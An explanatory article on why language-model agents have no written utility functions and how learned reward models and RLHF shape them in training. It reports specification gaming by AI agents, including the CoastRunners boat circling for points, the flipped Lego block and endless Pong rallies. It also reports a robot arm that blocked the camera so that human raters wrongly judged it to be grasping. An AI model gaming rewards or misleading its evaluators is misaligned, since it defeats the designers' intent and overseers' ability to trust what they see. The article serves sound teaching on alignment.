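# Why language-model agents are not given written utility functions, and how learned reward models take their place in training

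## Utility functions, reward functions and language-model agents

A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. In the classical picture of rational choice, an agent estimates how likely each action is to lead to each outcome, uses these probabilities to calculate each action's average utility, and takes the action with the highest average. Artificial intelligence textbooks long used this as their model of a well-designed agent.

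Developers of agents built on large language models, the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, do not write utility functions for them, and a running agent has no step that would use one. Developers shape the agent's behaviour during training, partly with another number, the reward. Utility and reward both go up when things go well, but an agent with a utility function uses it to choose actions while running, whereas the training process uses reward to adjust the model.

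### A robot that weighs outcomes

Suppose a delivery robot has to take a parcel to a clinic, either through the park or along the road. The park is quicker, but parcels sometimes go missing there. The robot's owner gives a utility of 10 to a parcel that arrives on time, 6 to one that arrives late and −20 to one that never arrives, and stores these numbers in the robot's program along with the estimated probability of each outcome on each route.

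| Route | On time (10) | Late (6) | Lost (−20) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 8.3 |
| Road | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 8.4 |

The last column follows the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, where the expected utility of an act is a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

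Here A is the act, o ranges over the outcomes, P_A(o) is the probability of the outcome if the agent performs A, and U(o) is its utility. For the park the sum is 0.90 × 10 + 0.05 × 6 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.3. For the road it is slightly higher, 0.60 × 10 + 0.40 × 6 = 8.4, so the robot takes the road.

The sizes of the numbers matter, not just their order. If the owner decides that a lost parcel is only half as bad and changes −20 to −10, the ranking of the three outcomes stays the same, yet the expected utility of going through the park rises to 8.8 and the robot goes that way. But the owner could double every utility and then add 5 without changing any of the robot's decisions. As with a temperature scale, the zero and the unit are conventions, and only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities affect what the robot does.

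### Where the numbers come from

It may seem arbitrary to put a figure on a lost parcel. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer in 1944. They began with preferences and derived the numbers from them. The preferences in question are among lotteries, which are options that lead to particular outcomes with particular probabilities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four conditions, or axioms, on them:

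- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, it still does so when the same third lottery enters both options with the same probability.

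Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function on outcomes such that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the function's expected value is higher for the first. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

Continuity also lets us measure utilities. To find out how bad a late parcel is, we can ask the owner to compare a parcel that is certain to be late with a gamble in which the parcel either arrives on time or is lost. The owner then tells us what chance of on-time delivery would make the two equally good. An owner with the utilities above would answer 13/15, or about 87%, because 13/15 × 10 + 2/15 × (−20) = 6. An owner who dreaded loss more would require a higher chance.

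The axioms have critics. The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent without it would trade A for B, B for C, and then C plus a little money for A, ending where it started but poorer. Independence is harder to defend as a description of people. In a problem that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a draw from a hundred tickets of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many of the same people prefer 33 tickets that pay $2,500 to 34 tickets that pay $2,400, when all the other tickets pay nothing. The only difference between the two problems is that 66 of the tickets pay $2,400 in the first and nothing in the second, whichever option one takes. No assignment of utilities to the prizes yields both preferences.

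That complicates any attempt to recover a single scale of value from human choices, which is roughly what the designers of learned rewards do. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert concedes that the theorem justifies this in principle. But he adds that human preferences change with experience and depend on how a screen displays the choices, so a single number per text is at best a compressed summary of them.

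### Reward and policy

The robot above plans, using its stored utilities in a calculation before each trip. A robot can also learn, in which case it doesn't need this calculation.

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward after them, and changes so that the actions that earned high rewards become more likely. Lambert traces the term "reward" to psychologists' experiments on animal learning. Training changes the system's policy, which Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as a function π, where π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The aim is to raise the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

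A second robot has no stored utilities, and its policy starts at 50% park and 50% road. Its owner gives it the same numbers as before, but as rewards after each delivery. One of the simplest ways to update such a policy is REINFORCE, a rule that the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992. The policy keeps an adjustable score for the park, and a fixed formula converts that score into a probability, with zero giving 50%. After a trip through the park, the rule adds to the score the reward, times one minus the current probability of the park, times a small step size. With a step size of 0.1, one on-time delivery through the park adds 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5 to the score, and the probability of choosing the park rises from 0.50 to 0.62. If the robot loses the parcel on its next trip through the park, the reward of −20 lowers the probability to 0.44. After thousands of trips, the owner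 stops the updates and puts the robot to work.

Once training ends, the three numbers no longer affect the trained robot, and its policy alone determines how often it turns into the park. If the owner of the planning robot changes −20 to −10, that robot takes the other route the same afternoon. Edits to the trained robot's reward program, however, don't change its behavior until its owner trains it again.

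The distinction between planning and learning is less clear in some systems. Many reinforcement-learning programs also learn a value function, which estimates the future reward from a given state, and some use those estimates when they choose actions. A chess program that compares positions by their estimated chance of winning does something close to the first robot's calculation. Language-model agents ordinarily choose their actions without consulting such estimates.

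### One run of a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a large language model run in a loop with tools, so that its text output causes actions. The word "agent" has many uses, and Willison, in *Building effective agents*, complains that most people who use it assume everyone shares their definition. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses it only for systems in which the model directs its own process and tool use, and calls a system directed by prewritten code a "workflow". The steps of the loop are much the same across products. The following example uses the sequence described in *How to build an Anthropic agent loop*, a guide by the software vendor PromptLayer.

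A dispatcher types a request to get parcel 4471 to the clinic by noon. A program that contains no neural network combines the developer's general instructions, a description of each tool, and the dispatcher's request into one long text, called the context. One tool reports the condition of a path, and another sends a robot along a route.

The program passes the context to the language model, which breaks it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. So the model has a policy in Barto's sense, in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the network's output gives the probability of each action.

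After a few dozen tokens, the text contains a tool call, a short structured passage that names the path-condition tool and gives "park" as its argument. The model only produces text. The surrounding program recognises the passage, checks that the call is valid and runs the tool. The tool returns "The park path is flooded at the north gate", and the program adds this sentence to the context.

The model then computes new probabilities from the longer text. Before the report about the flood, it might have given "park" a probability of 0.55 as the robot's route and "road" 0.40. With the flood in the context, it might give "road" 0.97. The next tool call sends the robot by road, the tool reports success, and the model writes a closing message instead of making another call. The loop ends there, or earlier if the program reaches a limit set by the developer.

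No step involves looking up what an on-time parcel is worth. The 0.97 is the probability of a piece of text given the text before it, not the utility of taking the road or the probability that the parcel arrives by noon. The goal is a sentence in the context, with no number attached. Developers routinely shape the behaviour of coding agents through such sentences. Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, treats these agents as brute-force tools for finding solutions and writes of reducing a problem to a clear goal.

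A language model can write out its reasoning before it chooses, and that reasoning may well weigh a fast route against a risky one. It can even fill in a table like the robot's if the dispatcher asks for one. But the model generates the figures in that table in the same way as all its other tokens, and they affect its later choice only as more text in the context. The figures may also change if the request changes, whereas the planning robot's −20 stays as its owner set it.

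### Why there is no place to put one

The difficulty of adding a utility function to a language model goes back to pretraining, the long first phase in which a network learns from a huge body of text. At each position in the text, the network outputs probabilities for the next token. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. The penalty is 1.61 if that probability was 0.2, and 0.69 if it was 0.5. The program then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the penalty.

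That calculation has two inputs, a list of probabilities and the token that came next. It has no term for states of the world, such as a parcel being at the clinic, or for how good those states are. Training produces a single function from text to token probabilities, whereas the robot's program had three separate parts that its owner could open and edit: a list of outcomes, a table of probabilities linking routes to outcomes, and a column of utilities. A pretrained network surely holds a great deal of information about parcels and floods, since it could not predict text about them otherwise, but that information is spread across the weights in a form that nobody designed.

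A developer who wrote a utility function for a language model could not connect it directly to the network, because the function takes outcomes as input and the network outputs tokens. The developer would also need a list of the outcomes that matter, a predictor that estimates the probability of each one from a half-finished tool call, and a procedure for comparing expected utilities. This amounts to rebuilding the planning robot with a language model as one of its parts. That is feasible for a parcel with three possible outcomes, but nobody knows how to list the outcomes for an assistant that answers questions on law, cookery and grief in the same hour, let alone assign a utility to each.

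Developers can score a model's outputs much more easily than they can write a utility function for it. A person or a program assigns each finished response a number, called a reward, and training uses it to make similar responses more or less likely. Scoring doesn't require access to how the network represents the world. This method is reinforcement learning, with the pretrained network as the starting policy.

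### Three senses of having a utility function

Disputes over whether a language model "has a utility function" often depend on what the phrase means, and people use it in at least three ways.

In the strictest sense, an agent has a utility function if it computes one when it makes a choice. The planning robot does this. Language-model agents do not, because their developers write no such function and the loop never calls one. Developers can add something similar, for instance by generating several responses and keeping the one that a separate scoring model rates highest, but the added model computes that score, and it usually rates texts rather than outcomes. Training could also conceivably have produced a computation in the weights that plays the role of a utility function, even though nobody wrote it. Whether it has is an empirical question about trained models that cannot be answered from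 the structure of the loop.

Some people use "utility function" to mean whatever number drove the training. For language models, these numbers are the prediction loss in pretraining and the rewards in later phases. Calling them a utility function can be misleading, because the training program uses them to adjust the weights and stops using them when training ends. A model in use receives no reward for its answer and cannot check what the reward would have been, unless someone builds that in.

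Economists and philosophers frequently use "utility function" in a weaker sense, to mean a function that an observer ascribes to an agent because it fits the agent's choices. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem supports this sense. An Encyclopedia.com entry, also titled *Decision Theory*, states that rational agents only "act as if" they maximise expected utility and need not perform the calculation. A person who has never heard of utility can therefore have a utility function in this sense, and in principle so could a language model, if its choices among lotteries obeyed the four axioms closely enough.

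Several philosophers cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rational choice point out that an agent can be representable by a utility function without having one, because the same agent can also be represented in other ways, including some in which it fails to maximise expected utility. The encyclopedia's entry on decision theory discusses a further worry that almost any behaviour counts as consistent if the options are described flexibly enough. An ascribed utility function is therefore informative only if it predicts choices that the observer has not yet seen. Experiments are needed to establish whether trained models behave regularly enough for that. Even if they do, the function would describe the result of training, and the model would still contain no list of utilities that someone could edit.

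### How far training moves a policy

If people's numbers enter through training, then it matters how far training has shifted the policy, and researchers usually express this as a KL divergence, after the mathematicians Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who introduced the measure in 1951. For a trained policy π and a reference policy ρ, typically the same model before reinforcement learning,

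KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(x) × ln(π(x) / ρ(x))

where x runs over the possible outputs. Each term compares the new probability of an output with its old one, and the weights in the sum are the new probabilities.

Suppose a model had only two possible replies to the dispatcher, "road" and "park", and gave each a probability of 0.5 before training. If training moves them to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. A smaller move to 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.020, and no change gives zero. The divergence is much larger when the trained policy favours a reply that the reference policy almost never gave. Raising a reply's probability from 0.001 to 0.5, for example, gives 2.76. The divergence is also not symmetric, so swapping the two policies in the first example gives 0.511 instead of 0.368. Developers often subtract a multiple of the divergence from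 the reward, so that a change in behaviour is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by more than it raises this penalty.

They want the policy to stay close because a reward is nearly always a proxy, a measurable substitute for the true objective. The true objective is what the designers want, whether or not anyone can measure it. The robot's three numbers, for example, were a proxy for the clinic having what it needs. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the original observation in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy.

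## A boat race with a hand-written reward

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI were using video games to test reinforcement learning. One of the games was CoastRunners, a boat race. Most players think the goal is to finish the course quickly, ideally ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course. The researchers assumed that a boat with a high score would also race well, so they used the score as the reward.

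*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes how the agent learned to steer into an isolated lagoon and turn in a large circle, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than a boat could by completing the course normally.

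The learning algorithm had worked as intended, since circling in the lagoon earned a higher score than racing. The problem was the reward, which was a proxy for racing well and stopped matching that goal once an agent optimised the score hard enough.

### Paying for steps along the way

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues rebuilt the race on a small grid. The agent moves one square at a time around a track for up to 100 steps, and earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. The researchers also kept a second score, hidden from the agent, for how far it had travelled clockwise overall. Stepping back and forth on one arrow tile earns as many points as going round the track. The researchers trained agents with each of two learning algorithms, and both kinds collected high rewards by stepping back and forth instead of completing the race.

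Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, classify the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward, a reward for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn. Such a reward helps because an agent that starts with random moves may almost never reach the finish line, so a reward for finishing alone would give it very little to learn from.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged if the designer assigns a number to every state and bases the shaping reward only on changes in that number, with a small correction when later rewards count for less. Suppose the number is the boat's distance along the course. A boat that moves ten metres forward gains ten points and loses them if it goes back, so a loop through the lagoon earns nothing overall. The CoastRunners targets gave points on every lap of the lagoon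 and took none away when the boat returned.

Even a small reward for reaching an intermediate state can lead an agent away from the final goal. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the final goal gives a large reward, but the agent must then wait elsewhere for a very long time, which lowers its average reward. An agent that stays at an intermediate state can average a twentieth of the large reward per time step, which is more than it would average by going for the goal.

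### What designers leave out

Clark and Amodei thought the boat's behavior reflected a more general problem than carelessness, although anyone who had watched the game for long enough might have spotted the lagoon. They wrote that it is often hard or infeasible to capture exactly what we want an agent to do, so designers fall back on "imperfect but easily measured proxies". In this case, the game already computed a score, which could be used without anyone having to define a good race.

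Rewards for autonomous driving have the same problem. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving. In 13 of them, the reward encouraged behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. One of the 13 penalised lane changes. This penalty is easy to compute, but it would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

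Designers also omit things that seem too obvious to mention. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also contains electrical sockets, walls and much else that a robot could damage. A person asked to move the box would not need a list of these things, but a reward function gives no weight to anything its designer leaves out.

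A full list would be long even for a familiar task like driving. Knox and colleagues include progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. The designer has to measure each of these and combine them, with weights, into a single number. Passengers, manufacturers and regulators would presumably choose different weights, and Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well such a function serves the people it affects.

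Even a designer who knows what outcome to aim for may fail to foresee how an agent will satisfy the reward formula. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised that face without any stacking. The designer could have prevented this by also requiring the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the two blocks to line up, but conditions like these are easy to miss until an agent exploits their absence. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 such cases by 2020. They point out that better algorithms make precise rewards more important, because a weak algorithm may never find the trick.

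Experience does not seem to protect designers from these mistakes. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to write a reward for a tiny grid world. Food sits in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many steps as possible without being hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Each participant chose four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, and 53% of them wrote rewards for which the best policy failed at the task in some layouts of the grid.

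One participant gave a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. The highest reward is correctly assigned to being neither, but the best policy under these numbers is to stay at the water and drink forever. An agent that does this is only hungry, so it collects 0.3 at every step, while walking to the food risks a long stretch at −1. Most participants rated how good each situation was on its own, and only 30% remarked on how rewards add up over time.

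### How much harm an omission can do

A designer might still hope that a reward covering the most important things will do well enough. Suppose someone has 10 units of a resource to split between two things they value, a and b. Their true utility is √a + √b, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before, but the reward depends only on a.

| Units (a, b) | Reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|
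| (2, 8) | 2 | 4.24 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 4.47 |
| (8, 2) | 8 | 4.24 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 3.16 |

An agent that starts at (2, 8) and moves units from b to a raises true utility at first, because a is scarcer. True utility peaks at (5, 5), returns to its starting value at (8, 2), and then falls well below it. The reward rises steadily throughout, so the agent can't tell from it when to stop.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this. In their model, the world has L attributes that a person cares about, and the person gives a robot a fixed reward that depends on only J of them, with J smaller than L. Three assumptions do most of the work:

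- The person's utility rises with every attribute, and the reward rises with every attribute it includes.
- The attributes compete for limited resources. Formally, a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. In the example above, C is a + b − 10.
- The robot keeps going until the reward is as high as it can be, or grows without limit.

If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute therefore ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could still trade a little of an omitted attribute for more of a rewarded one.

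This need not be a disaster, since the lowest possible value may be tolerable. In the example, b cannot fall below zero, so the damage stops at a utility of 3.16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns cases where an omitted attribute can fall much further. For any level of utility, however bad, full optimisation will push the person's utility below that level if at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. This is true whichever attributes the reward includes and whatever algorithm the robot uses. The theorem holds exactly when moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns like those in the example are one way to meet this condition.

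In the paper's example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being, but they reward only the first two because these are easier to measure. In the simulation, total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. Rewarding any other pair of these attributes also leads to a loss in the end.

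The theorem describes the limit of optimisation and does not predict how soon the decline begins. In the table, an agent that stopped anywhere between (2, 8) and (8, 2) would have done some good. Real training does stop, and KL-divergence penalties are one way to keep a policy from going too far. The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the reward during optimisation.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a person who updates a robot's reward at regular intervals to favor whichever attributes currently add the most utility per unit of resource. When a is 2 and b is 8, an extra unit of a adds about 0.35 utility and an extra unit of b about 0.18, so the person rewards a. When both are 5, an extra unit of either adds the same utility, and the person switches the robot off. This works if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the person to keep up.

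Another remedy is to forbid the robot from changing the omitted attributes, so that any gain in reward is a real gain. But at (2, 8) all 10 units are in use, so a robot that had to leave b at 8 could not raise a. The designer would also have to protect attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit is difficult.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) shows that simplifications of the true objective that look natural often leave room for reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose.

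### Games in which the score is the goal

Written rewards can also work very well. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained the program AlphaZero by giving it only the rules of chess and having it play against itself. It received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss at the end of each game. After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. The same method reached a superhuman level at Go.

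Hard optimisation did no harm in AlphaZero's case because the reward covered everything its designers wanted. They wanted a program that wins, the rules define a win, and a few lines of code can recognise one. With a reward like that, a surprising strategy is welcome. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished experts and proved pivotal in the game. If AlphaZero's designers had rewarded it for capturing pieces instead, it might well have captured pieces and lost.

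CoastRunners has a score too, and the agent's circling in the lagoon would have been a success if OpenAI had wanted only the highest score. Whether a written reward is safe to optimise therefore depends on whether a program can check exactly what people want. Developers have since found that programs can do this for many problems in mathematics and code, and they use written rewards again for those problems.

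### Questions without a score

Anyone with access to the code of CoastRunners could have written a better reward, because the program tracks the boat's position. Most requests to an assistant can't be checked this way. Suppose someone asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. A program can count the words in the answer, check the spelling and look for the word "doctor", but it has no variable for whether the advice is right for her, whether she understood it, or whether she has a kidney condition that she didn't mention. If developers rewarded the word "doctor", the model would probably learn to recommend seeing one even when the question had nothing to do with health.

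No formula for a helpful answer covers both the ibuprofen question and the pastry question, because one person needs a warning and the other needs a recipe. Even the same person may want a short answer one day and a long one the next. Amodei and colleagues expected that rewards for abstract goals would have to rely on concepts learned by neural networks, which can go badly wrong on unusual inputs. They also considered an ideal measure, how happy a user would be with the result after examining it for several hours, but nobody has time to do that for every training example.

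Clark and Amodei had already proposed three ways to reduce dependence on hand-written rewards. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. People could judge the agent's attempts, and very little of this feedback might have been enough to stop the boat from circling. An agent could also train on many similar games and infer a common-sense reward, such as one for finishing. They warned that an agent trained this last way, on racing games where leaving the road brings only a small penalty, might treat leaving the road as equally harmless in a new setting where the consequences are much worse.

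Using human judgement turned out to be the most useful of these proposals for language. Krakovna and colleagues note that it is often easier to tell whether an outcome is good than to specify in advance what would make it good. The woman with the tablets, or a pharmacist, can compare two answers without a formula for scoring them, and developers can train a network to predict such comparisons.

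## A backflip and text summaries with learned rewards

Before 2017, researchers who trained agents on human judgements mostly used small tasks. An agent that learns by trial and error can need thousands of hours of experience, and nobody can watch and score all of it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues avoided this problem by training a second neural network to predict people's judgements. People judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, and the network's predictions supplied the reward throughout training. Researchers now call such a network a reward model and the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

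### From choices to rewards

In one of the tasks, a simulated one-legged robot learns to do a backflip. It starts out moving at random. Every so often, a person watches two clips of it, each one or two seconds long, and picks the one that looks more like a backflip. The person can also call a tie. If the person answers "can't tell", the researchers discard the pair. The reward model trains on the answers while a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the robot's policy to earn more of the predicted reward. As the robot improves, people compare clips of its new behaviour.

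The reward model outputs a number for each moment of a clip, and the clip's reward is the sum of these numbers. To learn from choices, the training program needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If clips A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

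Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. Rewards of 1.2 and 0.2 differ by 1, which gives 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.73. Chess similarly uses the difference between two players' Elo ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

The penalty for each comparison, called the loss, has the same form as in pretraining:

loss = −ln P(chosen clip preferred to the other clip)

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Either way, the training program adjusts the network to raise the chosen clip's reward relative to the other's, but the push is almost three times as strong if the person chose B, the clip with the lower predicted reward. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip, so the loss is lowest when the two rewards are equal.

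The reward model learns its scores by fitting many overlapping choices at once, with no target scores to copy. The scores also predict which item people will choose in pairs that nobody has compared. If A is one point above B and B is one point above C, the formula predicts that people will choose A over C 88% of the time. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, the formula assumes that preferences are transitive.

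As with utilities, the zero point is arbitrary. But the gap between two rewards reflects how reliably people choose one clip over the other, not how much better they think it is. If one clip has a trivial flaw that everybody notices, the gap will be large.

People also sometimes press the wrong key. Under the plain formula, one wrong answer about a pair with a gap of 10 would add 10 to the loss, and training would distort the rewards to reduce it. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. This keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95, so no single answer can add more than about 3 to the loss.

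### Robots, Atari games and the backflip

Christiano and colleagues first tried the method on tasks that already had a written reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. In the Atari games, they also blacked out the on-screen score. Contractors read a short description of each task, then spent three to five seconds comparing a typical pair of clips, for a total of 30 minutes to five hours per experiment. In other runs, a program replaced the contractors and picked whichever clip had the higher true reward.

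On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the written reward. For Ant, a four-legged robot, people's answers worked better than the program's, apparently because the instructions told people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright. The written reward also included a bonus for standing upright, but it was less useful.

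Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, where random moves rarely overtake another car, people in effect supplied a shaping reward by favouring any progress towards overtaking. The agent trained on their comparisons beat one trained on the game's score with a similar algorithm. In Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human comparisons comes from a single training run, so small differences between these results mean little.

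The backflip had no ready-made reward. The researchers made about 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour, while the robot practiced for about 70 simulated hours. It learned to flip, land upright and flip again. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing their own reward function for the backflip. It multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with the robot's height, the work done by its joints and its backward speed. It had no term for a clean landing. The robot learned to flip with this reward too, but the researchers found the result "a lot less elegant".

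That verdict is the researchers' own opinion of two videos, so it is weak evidence about quality. The difference in effort is more informative. Writing the formula required knowledge of both the simulator and reinforcement learning and took twice as long, whereas anyone who knows what a backflip looks like can compare two attempts. Using human judgement also makes it easier to change the goal. With about 1,300 comparisons, the researchers trained an Enduro agent to drive level with other cars instead of overtaking them.

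### When the comparisons stopped

Christiano and colleagues also tested collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score. It played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

A program gave all the answers in this test, and nearly as many as in the normal runs, so the problem was their timing rather than human error or a shortage of answers. Early clips show an agent that plays badly, so they contain little of what a better player does. Once the agent could sustain a rally, the reward model had to extrapolate. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explain in *Learning through human feedback* that the model can then predict too high a reward for unfamiliar situations, which leads the agent to seek them out. The endless rally resembles the boat's circling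 in the lagoon, except that nobody wrote the faulty reward. If comparisons had continued, someone could have seen the rallies and chosen clips in which the agent scored, and the reward model would have learned from those choices.

Further comparisons help only if people can see what is wrong. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people comparing clips into thinking it was grasping the object. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

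### Summarising Reddit posts

A good summary, like a good backflip, is easier to recognise than to define. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to language models on several tasks, including summarisation. The labelers, hired to make the comparisons, favoured summaries copied from the original text and often disagreed with the researchers about quality. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues tried again in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), with larger models and much closer contact with their labelers.

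They used posts from the discussion site Reddit, where users often add a short summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". After filtering, they had 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. About two-thirds of the posts were about relationships.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which further trains a pretrained model to imitate example responses, in this case Reddit users' summaries of their own posts. SFT uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, and Stiennon and colleagues point out that this loss doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym. SFT also trains the model to imitate bad summaries along with good ones.

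Labelers then compared pairs of summaries of the same post. Before reading the post, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. The dataset has 64,832 comparisons. The researchers built the reward model by adding a final layer to a copy of the SFT model, so that it outputs a single number for a post and its summary. They trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss, using one reward for the whole summary instead of a sum over moments, and set the zero point so that the Reddit posters' own summaries scored 0 on average.

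The policy also started as the SFT model, and reinforcement learning then trained it on this reward:

R = r − β × ln(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))

Here x is the post, y is the summary, r is the reward model's output, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes y, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the SFT model writes it. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own summaries, is the KL divergence from the SFT model. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, and Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 for their main results. If training has made a summary 1,000 times more likely than it was under the SFT model, the penalty is 0.05 × ln 1,000, or about 0.35. Roughly, such a change is worthwhile only if the new summary scores 0.35 higher than the one it replaces. At that gap, the formula predicts that people will prefer the new summary 59% of the time.

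Labelers preferred the summaries of the smaller trained policy, which had 1.3 billion weights, to the Reddit posters' own 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had only had supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports 70% for a policy with 6.7 billion weights, or 65% after adjusting for length. Labelers tended to like longer summaries, and the policy had learned to write up to the length limit.

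The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the learned reward and how much from the labelers' work. The labelers spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues could not spend as much time collecting carefully written summaries for the SFT model to imitate. The SFT model's 43% therefore comes from imitating ordinary Reddit users, and better examples would presumably have raised it.

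To test whether the policy had learned anything beyond Reddit, the researchers gave it CNN and Daily Mail news articles without further training. Labelers rated the summaries from 1 to 7. All three models below have 6.7 billion weights.

| Source of the news summary | Average length (characters) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| RLHF on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| SFT on news | 300 | 5.40 |
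| Human-written highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The policy trained on Reddit comparisons came close to a model trained on news, though its summaries were not much more than half as long, so the reward model had evidently learned something about summaries in general. Coming close to the human-written highlights is weak evidence of quality, because copying an article's first three sentences beat them. The news sites had written many of these highlights for readers who had already seen the headline, so the highlights often left out a key point.

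### A written score for summaries

Researchers already had a written reward for summaries. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of measures that count the words, word pairs and word sequences that a summary shares with human-written ones. The simplest version counts single words. If the human summary is "the robot lost the parcel in the park", then "the robot found the parcel in the park" matches seven of the eight words even though it gets the outcome wrong. "A delivery went missing among the trees" matches only one word, although it conveys roughly the right event.

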